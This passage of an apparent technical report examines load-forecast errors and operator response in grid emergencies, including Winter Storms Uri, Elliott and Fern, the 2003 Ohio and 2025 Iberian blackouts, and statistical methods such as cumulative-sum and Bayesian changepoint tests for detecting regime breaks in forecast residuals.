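The system operators had advance warning of Uri. ERCOT's meteorologist began warning colleagues on 28 January, more than two weeks before the worst of the cold, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). The early load forecasts for Monday 15 February were still too low, most of all in MISO South, the southern part of a region that stretches from Canada to the Gulf coast. The megawatt forecasts below are calculated from the inquiry's percentages and rounded.

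| Days ahead | ERCOT forecast (MW) | Error | MISO South forecast (MW) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69,900 | −8.95% | 25,400 | −17.87% |
| 4 | 73,300 | −4.60% | 26,300 | −15.16% |
| 3 | 73,700 | −4.12% | 27,100 | −12.54% |
| 2 | 76,500 | −0.36% | 29,200 | −5.68% |
| 1 | 76,800 | −0.05% | 30,600 | −1.17% |
| Estimated actual peak | 76,819 | | 30,977 | |

The forecasts of SPP, which covers much of the central plains, were 2.8% too low four days ahead and 2.99% too high one day ahead.

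Most of MISO South's early error probably came from the weather forecast, because weather forecasts improve as the day approaches, while the relationship between temperature and demand hardly changes in four days. Staff also intervened at ERCOT and SPP. ERCOT normally uses one load model for a whole day, but in the week of 7 February its staff began using different models for different hours. Before the cold arrived, an SPP team that looks for risks in the forecasts warned the control room that the following week's load forecasts might be too low.

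These warnings came early enough to act on. On 11 February MISO ordered about 8,500 MW of slow-starting plants to prepare to run. SPP began committing plants earlier than usual so that their owners could buy gas before the Presidents' Day weekend. Most gas for the Saturday to Tuesday of that weekend is traded on the Friday. ERCOT cancelled 75 planned plant outages.

ERCOT's day-ahead error of 0.05% deserves some caution because the peak of 76,819 MW was never measured. Operators had been cutting customers off since 1:20 that morning, so the figure estimates what demand would have been without the cuts. If the estimate relied on the same kind of model as the forecast, the two would tend to agree. The evening before is a better check because ERCOT was still supplying everyone it could. It had forecast a peak of 70,327 MW for 14 February, 0.7% above the 69,871 MW it recorded.

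The next table shows unplanned power plant outages at the worst moment in each region, along with the error in the last forecast and the largest amount of demand that operators disconnected.

| | ERCOT | SPP | MISO South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead forecast error | 0.05% low | 2.99% high | 1.17% low |
| Outages from freezing (MW) | 29,704 | 12,472 | 8,247 |
| Outages from fuel problems (MW) | 4,400 | 9,866 | 3,671 |
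| Mechanical or electrical failures (MW) | 8,211 | 4,297 | 2,873 |
| Other causes (MW) | 3,617 | 792 | 775 |
| All unplanned outages (MW) | 45,932 | 27,427 | 15,566 |
| Demand disconnected (MW) | 20,000 | 2,718 | 700 |

These outage figures overstate the loss somewhat. They count a wind farm at its full rated output, which it rarely reaches in winter, and they include plants that had failed before the storm. Of the output that ERCOT could have expected, an average of 34,000 MW was still missing for more than two days. That is nearly half of ERCOT's highest recorded winter demand. A perfect forecast five days ahead would have added about 6,900 MW to ERCOT's expected peak. It might have prompted earlier warnings, but ERCOT already had every available plant running on 14 February.

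Fuel shortages and power cuts also made each other worse. No gas production site in the inquiry's sample had identified itself to its electricity supplier as critical. When operators began disconnecting customers, some gas facilities that supplied power plants lost electricity.

ERCOT's operators had under an hour to respond once the grid began to fail in the early hours of 15 February. They ordered the first 1,000 MW of disconnections at 1:20 am and had ordered 10,500 MW by 2:00. Frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for four minutes and 23 seconds. After nine minutes below that level, relays would have begun to disconnect about 17,000 MW of generation, which could have blacked out the whole Texas grid.

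Two of the assumptions behind ERCOT's automation also failed. Some plants' representatives did not promptly update how much reserve their plants could provide, and ERCOT found out only afterwards. And with most governors already at their limits, the same loss of power made frequency fall faster. At 1:18 am, frequency fell by 2.59 thousandths of a hertz per second for every 100 MW lost, and two minutes later it fell by 4.35 thousandths. Neither change would have appeared as an error in the load forecast.

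### Elliott, December 2022

The forecasts for Elliott were much worse. FERC and NERC compared peak forecasts that eight system operators made one to four days ahead. The mean absolute percentage error was about 11.25% for 23 December and 8.51% for 24 December, while many of these organisations normally aim for 3% or less. Only eight of the 64 forecasts were too high. When most forecasts err in the same direction, operators can't count on a neighbour's surplus to cover their own shortage.

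As in Uri, the cold was expected. The National Weather Service warned of it on 14 December, and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, recognised the threat the same day. SPP and MISO followed on 15 December, and PJM's weather forecasters alerted its dispatchers on 19 December. But a forecaster can know that a storm will be severe without knowing how many megawatts to add to the demand forecast.

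Better weather forecasts alone would not have made the load forecasts accurate. After the storm, several system operators reran their load forecasts with the observed temperatures, and the results were still off. This suggests that the forecasts failed both because the temperature inputs were wrong and because the relationship between temperature and demand had changed.

Some operators corrected their forecasts by hand. LG&E/KU, a pair of Kentucky utilities, and Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, included an "adder", extra demand to cover possible forecast error. They had the lowest errors of the eight for 24 December. Two utilities on one day are weak evidence, and almost any addition would have helped because nearly all the forecasts were too low. In an ordinary cold spell, the same adder might lead operators to start plants that nobody needs. Still, the correction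 was simple and required no new model or data from the storm.

Santee Cooper and LG&E/KU had more accurate forecasts, but both still had to disconnect customers during the storm. Santee Cooper disconnected 86 MW on the morning of 24 December. TVA disconnected far more, starting with about 1,500 MW at 5:51 am and rising to about 3,200 MW at 6:12. Duke Energy's two systems in the Carolinas disconnected about 1,000 MW each. System operators in the Southeast disconnected more than 5,400 MW in total, at different times, the largest such cut in the history of the eastern grid.

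The main reason was again the loss of plants. Unplanned outages peaked at 90,500 MW. On the morning of 24 December, about 57,000 MW of PJM's capacity was unavailable. Its winter plan had allowed for 16,500 MW of outages, with separate allowances for losing its largest single source of supply and for a spell without wind or sun. By comparison, the plan put peak demand in an extreme winter only about 6,900 MW above that in a normal one. PJM's biggest planning error was in forecasting how many plants would work.

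PJM could do little to correct that error in advance, because it relied on what plant owners reported. Many owners overstated what their plants could do, and PJM learned of the failures only when it expected the plants to start. More than three quarters of the units that failed because of freezing did so at temperatures above the minimum their owners had documented. From about 8 am to 5 pm on 23 December, PJM lost more than 2,200 MW of generation an hour. It avoided cutting customers off, partly by calling on large customers who had agreed to reduce their use.

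Forecast error was still a bigger part of the shortage than in Uri. TVA's cut of 3,200 MW was meant to be 10% of its peak, so its peak was about 32,000 MW. The eight system operators' average error for 23 December was 11.25%, which would have been about 3,600 MW at TVA. By comparison, TVA's unplanned outages grew by 6,000 MW between about 1 and 8 a.m. that day. The comparison is rough, because TVA's own error may have differed from the average, and the average includes forecasts made four days ahead, which were generally worse. But it suggests that low forecasts could account for a substantial part of the gap between what operators had planned for and what they faced.

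The two causes also overlap. Many gas plants were unavailable because their owners had not arranged fuel in advance, and no gas was left to buy by the time the system operator ordered the plants to run. A forecast that is too low makes such late orders more likely, since the operator sees no need for the plant until demand starts to exceed the forecast. An outage recorded as a fuel problem may therefore have started with a bad load forecast. FERC and NERC recommended planning several days ahead for a wider range of both demand and outages, which affects how much reserve to hold.

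### California, August 2020

California had rotating power cuts on 14 and 15 August 2020, during a heat wave across much of the western United States. The state's system operator, utility regulator and energy commission identified three causes in their official root-cause analysis. The heat pushed demand above the level the state had planned for. Planning had not kept up with the growth of solar power, so there was too little supply in the early evening, when the sun goes down but homes are still hot. Some practices in the day-ahead market made the shortage worse.

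The third cause was mostly a matter of what electricity retailers bid for, although it looks like a forecasting failure. They scheduled less demand in the day-ahead market than their customers went on to use, so the market program calculated that California had power to spare and allowed more exports than the state could support. The system operator's own load forecast is separate from these bids, as it is at PJM, and improving it would not by itself have corrected them. A better forecast also would not have added the evening supply that the state lacked, because that decision had been made years earlier. California could not simply import more, because the neighbouring states were hot as well.

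Patel (2026) reported in *From Tail Risk to Design Baseline* that system planners and grid operators were now treating extreme heat as an assumed operating condition, with drought, growing demand and fuel concerns adding to the pressure.

### The cold of early 2026

In January and February 2026 the eastern half of the United States had another long cold spell, beginning with Winter Storm Fern. FERC's *System Performance Review of the Winter 2026 Arctic Cold Period*, a joint review with NERC published in September, found no significant disruption to gas or electricity. In announcing it, FERC credited emergency orders from the Secretary of Energy and the recommendations from earlier storm reviews. Howland (2026), in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, also pointed to transfers of power between regions, which had been hard to arrange during Elliott because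 so many neighbouring regions were short of power at once.

Better load forecasts are not among these reasons. The peaks were close to what some system operators had expected before the winter. New York's system operator recorded a peak of 24,317 MW, after forecasting 24,200 MW in its baseline and 25,239 MW for an unusually cold winter (NYISO, 2026). New England's peak of 20,182 MW was slightly above the forecast for normal conditions, according to ISO Newswire's *Winter 2025/2026 recap* (2026). But these seasonal forecasts cover a typical or an extreme winter, not any given day, so they are little evidence of whether the day-ahead models had become better at handling severe cold.

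Temperatures from 26 to 30 January were also warmer than expected, according to PJM's own review, as reported in Cape Gazette's *PJM* (2026). Closed schools and offices lowered demand further. Even so, demand on 29 and 30 January ranked among PJM's ten highest winter peaks.

Plant performance made a clearer difference. PJM's outages averaged 18,000 to 19,000 MW, as RTO Insider reported, against an expected 15,900 MW, so the estimate was still about 2,000 to 3,000 MW too low. In Elliott, the shortfall from the winter plan was about 40,000 MW. The two shortfalls aren't fully comparable, since the first is based on an average over the cold spell and the second comes from Elliott's worst morning, but this doesn't explain the whole difference between them. That difference is also much larger than any improvement a better load model could have made.

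ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) reports that the Texas grid operator got through the storm without declaring an energy emergency or asking customers to conserve power. ERCOT attributed this partly to better cold protection for equipment and a new dispatch system. It also mentioned progress in understanding how customers behave in severe weather, though none of these accounts credits the forecasters more directly than that.

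Fuel remained a weak point. In New York, limits on gas supply forced some plants out of service, and shortly after the day-ahead market results came out, NYISO had to order extra plants to run. Oil supplied 28% of the state's power at the peak hour. NYISO said operators prioritized managing oil stocks so that plants could keep running until the cold ended. New England burned about half of its stored oil.

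A long cold spell calls for a forecast of total electricity use over the whole period. Over the 19 days from 23 January to 10 February, New England used about 7,669 gigawatt-hours. If a forecast of that total were 3% too low, the region would need another 230 gigawatt-hours, and with gas pipelines full, much of it might have to come from the same oil tanks. Daily errors that operators could easily cover with reserve can therefore add up to a fuel shortage.

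The margin in 2026 may have been thinner than the lack of power cuts suggests. The system ran "very close to the edge" during Fern, according to *Five Winters After Uri* (Patel, 2026). In November, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (Walton, 2026) reported NERC's warning that pipeline and transmission limits could still cause shortages in parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England during extreme weather.

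### What the meters record during a storm

Each storm provides some of the data forecasters lack, but the data are often misleading because meters record only the electricity that customers received. If operators cut off 20,000 MW, as they did during Uri, recorded demand falls by that amount on one of the coldest days in the data. A model trained on the raw record would predict that people use less electricity when it gets that cold.

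Appeals to save energy and contracts with large customers distort the record less visibly. After Fern, ERCOT (2026) estimated that its large customers had cut demand by nearly 9,000 MW on the Monday morning, including about 4,200 MW from oil and gas operations and about 4,100 MW from cryptocurrency miners. Steel mills, data centres and hydrogen plants made up the rest. ERCOT added these reductions back and put the peak at 84,558 MW, which implies metered demand of about 75,600 MW. The adjustment does not include closed schools and other businesses, because ERCOT had no figures for them.

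The adjustments can also be wrong. During Elliott, PJM first estimated that its customers had cut demand by 7,400 MW, but later found that the reduction was only about 3,500 MW. For system operators that had asked customers to cut back, FERC and NERC calculated forecast errors against an estimate of what demand would otherwise have been. If that estimate is thousands of megawatts too high, the forecast looks worse than it was, and a model retrained on the estimate will predict too much demand in the next storm.

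ERCOT's lower figure for Fern is the better one to train on if miners and oil companies will cut back again in the next storm, but the higher figure is safer if they might not. Whether they cut back depends on prices, contracts and their own decisions, so meter readings alone can't settle it. An operator who has spoken to them may predict this better than the model.

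## What do blackouts show about when people can take over?

An operator usually has hours to correct a day-ahead forecast, but may have far less time when the network itself begins to fail. On 14 August 2003, operators in Ohio had more than an hour in which they might have prevented a blackout that affected about 50 million people, but they didn't know that their alarm software had failed. On 28 April 2025, the grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in under 90 seconds, too fast for operators to stop it. The automatic defences didn't stop it either, because engineers had designed them for a different kind of emergency.

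### Ohio, August 2003

August 14, 2003, was hot but not exceptional. FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid in northern Ohio, reached a peak demand of 12,165 MW, well below its record of 13,299 MW. Several large Midwestern operators had forecast too little demand all week. But according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the grid could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures at 15:05, and nothing in its electrical condition before then directly caused the blackout.

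By that time, however, two important tools had stopped working. The state estimator at MISO, which oversaw the grid across much of the Midwest, failed first. At about 12:15 it gave a result with a large error because its data didn't show that a line was out of service. An analyst turned off the program's automatic five-minute runs to look for the fault, corrected it by 13:00, then forgot to turn the runs back on and went to lunch. Colleagues noticed at about 14:40, but the estimator failed again because it lacked the status of another line. A MISO operator wrongly said that this line was in service, and the mistake wasn't cleared up until a phone call to PJM at about 15:30.

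FirstEnergy's alarm software, which alerts operators when equipment changes state or a measurement crosses a limit, stalled shortly after 14:14. The server running it failed at 14:41. As designed, the computers moved the program to a backup server, but it was still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Automatic messages alerted the company's IT staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08 and saw that every program was running. The alarms still weren't working, but the IT staff didn't tell the control room about the failure or ask whether the alarms had come back.

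This was a silent tool failure, in which a tool stops working but the operator sees what they would see if nothing were wrong. A screen with no new alarms looks the same whether the grid is quiet or the alarm software has failed. FirstEnergy's paper charts were misleading in a similar way. The paper kept moving while the pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading, and the investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

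| Time | Event | Minutes until the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator stops giving usable results | 231 |
| 13:31 | A 597 MW generating unit on Lake Erie fails | 154 |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls | 112 |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails, and a message alerts IT staff | 72 |
| 15:05 | The first major line trips | 60 |
| 15:32 | The second major line trips | 34 |
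| 15:41 | The third major line trips | 24 |
| 15:45 | The shift supervisor tells a manager that they seem to be losing the system | 21 |
| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line trips, and the cascade begins | 0 |

The first three lines each tripped, or disconnected automatically, after touching an overgrown tree. All three were within their emergency limits, and the first was carrying only 44% of its limit. Those limits were valid only if the space under the wires was clear. As each line failed, its power moved to the remaining lines, and smaller lines began to overheat and sag too.

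The Sammis–Star line disconnected without touching anything. Its relay, a device that disconnects a line when it detects a short circuit, measured a very high current and a low voltage. Those readings normally mean a short circuit, but this time overloading caused them. Within about six minutes, the northeastern grid had broken into separate pieces.

### Could the operators have prevented it?

People outside FirstEnergy's control room noticed the trouble well before its operators did. AEP, a neighbouring utility, called at 14:32 to say that a line the two companies shared had briefly tripped. FirstEnergy's alarm system had failed, so its operators had no alarm for the trip and let the matter drop. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from equipment at its own end of the line, and FirstEnergy's operator replied that without any alarms, they saw no problem. A minute later, AEP dismissed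 its own evidence as a "fluke". FirstEnergy's operators had rejected a correct report because they trusted the failed alarm system, and their confidence made AEP doubt the report as well.

More calls followed, including three from a nuclear plant about voltage spikes. At 15:42 an operator finally told the IT staff that nothing seemed to be updating on the computers.

If the IT staff had called the control room when the backup server failed at 14:54, the operators would have had about 12 minutes before the first major line tripped and 72 before the cascade. They could have searched their displays by hand, although screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds sometimes took up to 59. They could also have asked AEP and MISO, which were still receiving accurate data from FirstEnergy's computers, but someone would still have had to interpret that data. MISO's alarms registered the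 loss of the first line only as the opening of certain circuit breakers, and its staff didn't look up which line that meant until the evening.

The most effective remedy was to disconnect some customers. The investigators modelled a cut of 500 MW, about 7% of Cleveland–Akron demand, before 15:41 and found that it would have kept Sammis–Star from tripping. It might not have saved the third line, which was already hitting a tree. The rules then gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes after losing a line to make the grid able to survive another failure. If the operators had known about the first line and used the full 30 minutes, they would have been too late to save the second line, which tripped 26 minutes after the first, but they would still have had time to make the 500 MW cut.

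It is less certain that the operators would have done it. FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers remotely, and its plan for rotating power cuts required staff to travel to the switches. The operators knew from about 15:45 that the grid was in trouble, but in the 21 minutes they had left, they neither declared an emergency nor cut demand. They had never trained for emergencies on a simulator, and at 15:56 they still thought the main fault was on AEP's network. An earlier warning would have given them time to act, but they also needed a plan and practice in using it.

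The server failures also stopped FirstEnergy's automatic generation control twice, for about 15 minutes each time. The investigators found no sign that this contributed to the blackout. For most of that afternoon, FirstEnergy could manage without automatic control of its plants, but it needed to know which lines were in service.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The Iberian blackout began with high voltage. Like frequency, voltage has to stay within limits, but it differs from place to place. Operators control it through reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and equipment containing coils or capacitors, doing no useful work on average. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Power lines can do either, producing it when lightly loaded and absorbing it when heavily loaded. *The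 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that reactive power cannot travel far without large differences in voltage, so each area needs its own equipment to control it.

Ten conventional power plants were controlling voltage in Spain that day, fewer than usual, partly because of a fire at one plant. Few of the ten were in the southwest, where most of the wind and solar farms are.

In the half hour before the collapse, operators had dealt with another problem, swings in power and voltage that began at 12:03 and again at 12:19 and lasted a few minutes each time. Following a protocol that the French and Spanish system operators had agreed in advance, they reconnected ten lines, reduced exports to France and disconnected some equipment that was holding voltage down. They also set a direct-current link to France to carry a constant flow. The swings stopped, but most of these measures raised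 the voltage, partly because the lines were now carrying less power. At 12:32, voltage on the main 400-kilovolt (kV) network was still within limits, below 420 kV.

A panel of 49 experts from Europe's system operators and regulators investigated the blackout. ENTSO-E, the association of European system operators, published the panel's findings in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The timeline below combines those findings with details from Bialek.

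| Time | Event | Seconds until total collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise as large wind and solar plants begin cutting output, by about 500 MW in all | 84 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation | 27 |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip, with a loss of 727 MW | 8 |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces trip within a second, with a loss of 928 MW | 7 |
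| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic power cuts begin | 5 |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect | 3 |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects | 0 |

Each loss of generation made the next one more likely. The plants that tripped had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose when they disconnected. Less power also flowed to other regions, which left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage further. The direct-current link, still on its constant setting, kept exporting power while the grid was running short.

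According to ENTSO-E's summary, the panel concluded that the blackout resulted from many interacting factors, including the swings, weak voltage control, rapid cuts in output and plants disconnecting. The panel could not establish why most of the plants in the 928 MW group had tripped.

### Why voltage control was too slow

Shunt reactors are large coils that operators connect to the grid to absorb reactive power and bring voltage down. They had helped keep voltage stable until 12:32, when about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use. Operators had disconnected some of the rest only minutes earlier, because voltage had dipped during the swings. In Spain people switch reactors by hand, so someone has to notice the rise, choose a reactor and send the command. Voltage rose for 57 seconds before the transformer near Granada tripped, which wasn't enough time for operators to do this. In France,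 according to Bialek, about half the reactors can connect automatically when voltage rises quickly.

Operators also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid required and what power plants were supplying, according to pv magazine. That gap was large. Spanish rules expected conventional plants to match a target for reactive power at least 75% of the time, but several fell short and faced no penalty. As in Ohio, operators were relying on something that wasn't working as they assumed.

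Most wind and solar plants in Spain did not respond to voltage, because the rules required them to run at a fixed power factor. A plant run this way absorbs reactive power in constant proportion to the power it generates. For example, a solar farm might generate 100 MW and absorb 20 megavars (Mvar), the unit of reactive power. If it cuts its output to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10 Mvar, and the voltage around it rises, even if it was already too high.

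The same farm could have done the opposite. An inverter, the electronic device that connects a solar farm to the grid, has a limited capacity that real and reactive power share:

capacity² = (real power)² + (reactive power)²

With a capacity of 110 MVA, the inverter can absorb about 46 Mvar when it generates 100 MW and about 98 Mvar when it generates 50 MW, though other limits may apply in practice. Cutting output therefore lets the plant absorb more reactive power, but the fixed ratio makes it absorb less. Portugal already required wind and solar plants above 1 MW to help control voltage, and it had no voltage trouble until Spain's collapse spread across the border.

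Spain's system operator, Red Eléctrica, had seen this weakness before the blackout. It had asked to change the rule and was waiting for the regulator's approval, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). Red Eléctrica began authorising renewable plants to control voltage in October 2025.

Red Eléctrica (2025) said that its reactors had worked correctly and that such devices cannot replace the continuous control that power plants were obliged to provide, while the panel recommended both automating the reactors and improving the plants' response. Both points seem sound, because a reactor switches on in one step and cannot follow a changing voltage closely, but automatic switching could have started during the first minute, when the voltage was rising more slowly. The panel's simulations showed that more reactive power in reserve could have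 prevented the cascade, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Legal responsibility is still unsettled, as Spain's regulator opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and several power companies in April 2026 and had not announced the results by August.

### Why the automatic defences failed

Automatic load shedding uses relays to cut off customers when frequency falls, and is meant for a grid with too little generation. It worked as designed in the blackout in Spain and Portugal, but frequency was falling only because high voltage was disconnecting power plants. Cutting off customers raised the voltage further, because they had been absorbing reactive power and their loss left the lines more lightly loaded. This probably didn't change the outcome, since the investigation found that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout. More heavy spinning generators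 would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe either.

Other automatic devices helped cause the collapse. Overvoltage relays disconnect a plant to protect its equipment. Spanish rules allowed voltage on the main network to reach 435 kV at times. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, which left almost no margin. Some relays were set below the required level, and some acted instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Bialek notes that voltage on the network was still under 435 kV when many plants disconnected.

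A fallback therefore has to suit the emergency in which it acts. Load shedding would have been the right response to a shortage of generation, and disconnecting the Sammis–Star line would have been the right response to a short circuit. In both cases, the equipment reacted to measurements that usually indicate those problems but this time had other causes. An operator might have recognized the difference with more time, but nobody had enough at Sammis–Star or in the last seconds of the Iberian collapse. Engineers would have had to consider these cases when they chose the settings.

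### Decisions by available time

The table sorts decisions from the two blackouts and the 2021 Texas power cuts by how long an operator has between learning of a problem and the last moment when action would help. The boundaries between rows are approximate.

| Time available | Examples | What the operator can do | What has to be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a second | Disconnecting a plant or line to protect it | Nothing, so a fallback must replace them | Relay settings that engineers have checked against unusual conditions, including high voltage |
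| Seconds | Stopping the voltage rise after the Granada trip | Only approve a plan beforehand | Reactors that switch automatically and plants that respond to voltage |
| Minutes | Damping the swings in Spain, cutting demand in Texas | Decide, but only among prepared actions | Working displays, remote switches and practice |
| Hours | Starting another plant to control voltage, working around dead alarms | Decide | A warning that something is wrong |

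When a failure unfolds in seconds, the operator on shift can influence it only by acting in advance. For example, if voltage is unsteady that morning, they could lower the voltage at which reactors connect automatically.

Operators can carry out a prepared plan in a few minutes, but they can rarely devise one in that time. In Texas, operators began ordering power cuts as frequency fell. FirstEnergy's operators had 21 minutes after they recognised the danger and ordered none. Finding the cause can be the hardest part. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes how a broken wire tripped a major line, and generation in one area then dropped unexpectedly. Within a couple of minutes, other lines were overloading. An operator could reroute power in that time if someone had already worked out how, but would have little chance of finding out why generation had dropped.

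When a tool fails without alerting operators, they have less time to decide what to do. The problem in Ohio developed over nearly two hours, which should have been long enough for operators to check the network, call neighbouring grid operators and send staff to the switches. But they learned of it so late that they had only minutes to decide.

Spain's operators also had hours to decide how many plants to run for voltage control, a decision that might have mattered. The number of large generators able to provide it was the lowest in recent years, according to EPRI, an American power industry research institute. Sara Aagesen, Spain's energy minister, said that the grid had been unstable since nine that morning and that control centres had been making calls about it. Red Eléctrica ordered one more plant to start, but the grid collapsed before the plant could connect.

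## How can a system tell that its regime has broken?

Load-forecasting software can look for a regime break in its residuals, its inputs, disagreement among several models, and outside news. Residuals give the firmest evidence, but only after the forecasts have started to miss. Inputs and news can give days of warning, but an input check misses a lockdown in ordinary weather, and news helps only if somebody enters it into the system.

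### Adding up the residuals

After a break, residuals tend to keep the same sign for days, so it helps to add them up. The cumulative-sum test, which factories have long used to monitor production, starts from the standardised daily error z(t). This is the day's residual divided by the standard deviation, or typical size, of such residuals in normal times. The test calculates

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

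and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting k each day stops small random errors from piling up. S can't fall below zero, so a run of negative errors can't hide a later rise. This sum catches demand that is higher than forecast. A lockdown lowers demand, so the software also needs a second sum with the sign of z(t) reversed.

With k = 0.5, h = 5 and no random noise, a lasting bias of 3 adds 2.5 to S each day, so S goes from 2.5 to 5.0 to 7.5 and triggers the alarm on day 3. A bias of 1 adds only 0.5 a day, so S reaches 5.0 on day 10 and triggers the alarm on day 11. A single error of 4 raises S to just 3.5, and seven days without error bring it back to zero.

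The French lockdown was close to the first case. The average absolute error of EDF's ordinary model rose from 1.39% to 4.83%, mostly in one direction. If the earlier errors were normally distributed, their standard deviation was about 1.7%. The lockdown bias was therefore nearly 3 standard deviations, and the test would probably have raised an alarm on day 3.

Forecasters prepare the forecast for day 5 on the morning of day 4, when day 3 is the last complete day in the data. An alarm triggered by day 3's data can improve the forecast for day 5 at the earliest, after four days of bad forecasts, and Winter Storm Elliott was over by then. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) adds that real demand measurements may take hours or days to arrive, although its own experiments assume that they are available at once.

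A lower threshold shortens the detection delay but causes more false alarms. The table uses a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed errors, with one sum for each direction of error. The alarm days are again calculated without noise.

| Threshold h | Average time between false alarms | Alarm for a bias of 3 | Alarm for a bias of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 170 days | Day 2 | Day 9 |
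| 5 | 470 days | Day 3 | Day 11 |
| 8 | 26 years | Day 4 | Day 17 |

Raising h from 5 to 8 nearly eliminates false alarms and delays the alarm for a large break by only one day, but it delays the alarm for a small break by almost a week. Running more tests also produces more false alarms. A system operator that ran the test with h = 5 on 20 separate zones would get one about every three and a half weeks.

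The test should use the residuals of a model that isn't adapting. A filter like EDF's adapts to new conditions, which shrinks its residuals within days and could keep S below the threshold. The test can also stop running without anyone noticing, as Ohio's alarm software did in 2003, so its display should show when it last ran.

### Persistent errors

The false-alarm rates in the table are too low for electricity demand, because a day with a high residual tends to follow another. *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (2026) measured this persistence in 264 series of day-ahead forecast errors from New York State, using the Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 for independent errors. All 264 series were above 0.5, with a median of 0.749. The typical size of a sum of n errors grows roughly as n to the power of this exponent. At the median, a 14-day sum is therefore about 7.2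 times the typical error for one day, compared with 3.7 times for independent errors. A cumulative-sum test designed for independent errors would often mistake a run of high residuals for a break.

*Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (Nikseresht, 2026) describes a detector that accounts for persistence in forecast residuals. It predicts each day's average residual from earlier ones and keeps only the unpredicted part, the innovation. For each possible starting day in the past 60 days, it then calculates how many times more probable the innovations would be if demand had shifted on that day than if nothing had changed. It raises an alarm when the highest of these ratios reaches a threshold A.

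Nikseresht proves that the average time to a false alarm is at least A days, or five years when A = 1,826, however persistent the errors are. The proof assumes bell-shaped errors whose pattern of persistence is stable and known, but in practice the software has to estimate that pattern from past data.

Persistence also delays the alarm, because a lasting shift looks much like the long runs of same-sign errors that occur without one. These are Nikseresht's theoretical delays for A = 1,826, with the shift measured in standard deviations of the innovations.

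| Persistence d | Days to detect a shift of 1 | Days to detect a shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 16 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 67 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 350 | 14 |

A delay of 350 days does less harm than its length suggests, because a forecast that accounts for persistence already moves toward the new level of demand. The total extra squared error before the alarm is about the same in every case.

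On PJM's data, where d was about 0.2, the detector raised an alarm on 5 April 2020. It dated the shift to 9 March and estimated a drop of 3,890 MW. A second alarm, on 22 June, dated the recovery to 2 June. In New England, eight of the 11 alarms over nine years gave a date within days of a documented event, such as the ice storm of December 2008. Correcting the forecast after each alarm hardly made it more accurate, because the forecast had already adapted. Nikseresht sees the alarms' value in showing operators when demand shifted and by how much. PJM's operators already knew about the pandemic by April, so the estimate of 3,890 MW was probably more useful to them than the alarm.

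Even with hindsight, breaks are hard to count. A common method adds breaks to the record until the better fit no longer justifies the extra complexity. Nikseresht proves that if errors are persistent and the record is long enough, this method will almost certainly find breaks that never happened. The method chose six breaks in each region, the most it could. The corrected method found four in New England and one in PJM, which was in May 2019, not in March 2020 when the pandemic began. It probably missed the pandemic shift in PJM because the search considered only regimes of at least 90 days, and the shift lasted 85 days by the detector's dates.

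### The probability of a break

Bayesian changepoint detection gives the operator a probability that the regime has broken, instead of an alarm. It assigns a probability to each possible run length, which is the number of days since the last break. Every day, each run length either grows by one or returns to zero, and engineers choose the chance of a return to zero in advance. The software then raises the probability of the run lengths that best predicted the day's error and lowers that of the rest.

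Suppose that breaks occur once in 1,000 days on average, that normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, and that the bias after a break is random, with a standard deviation of 3. If the error is 3 on three days in a row, the probability of a recent break rises to 2%, then 54%, then 99%. After the first day, chance is still a more likely explanation than a break because breaks are so rare. If the error is instead 1 every day, the probability takes about 17 days to reach 50%.

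These probabilities are correct if the assumed break rate and error distributions are correct. The method in this form also assumes that errors within a regime are independent, so persistent errors make it overconfident. Unlike Nikseresht's detector, it sets no limit on false alarms. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) applied a run-length method to hour-ahead demand in March 2020, when electricity use in its data changed from a daily cycle to a nearly constant level. Hourly data allow a faster response than daily data, though less than 24 times faster, because errors in neighbouring hours are similar.

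### Why prediction intervals fail after a break

A model's prediction interval usually reflects the size of its past errors, so after a break it describes conditions that no longer exist. If errors are normally distributed, a lasting bias of one standard deviation lowers a 90% interval's true coverage to 74%, and a bias of three lowers it to 9%. The interval on the operator's screen stays as narrow as it was before the break, so it is unreliable when the operator most needs to know how wrong the forecast might be.

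Nikseresht tested two simple regression models with 90% intervals. The intervals covered 86% to 87% of outcomes in New England between 2008 and 2016, but only about 74% in PJM between 2019 and 2021. Two likely reasons are the pandemic and that the PJM models were trained on far fewer years of data.

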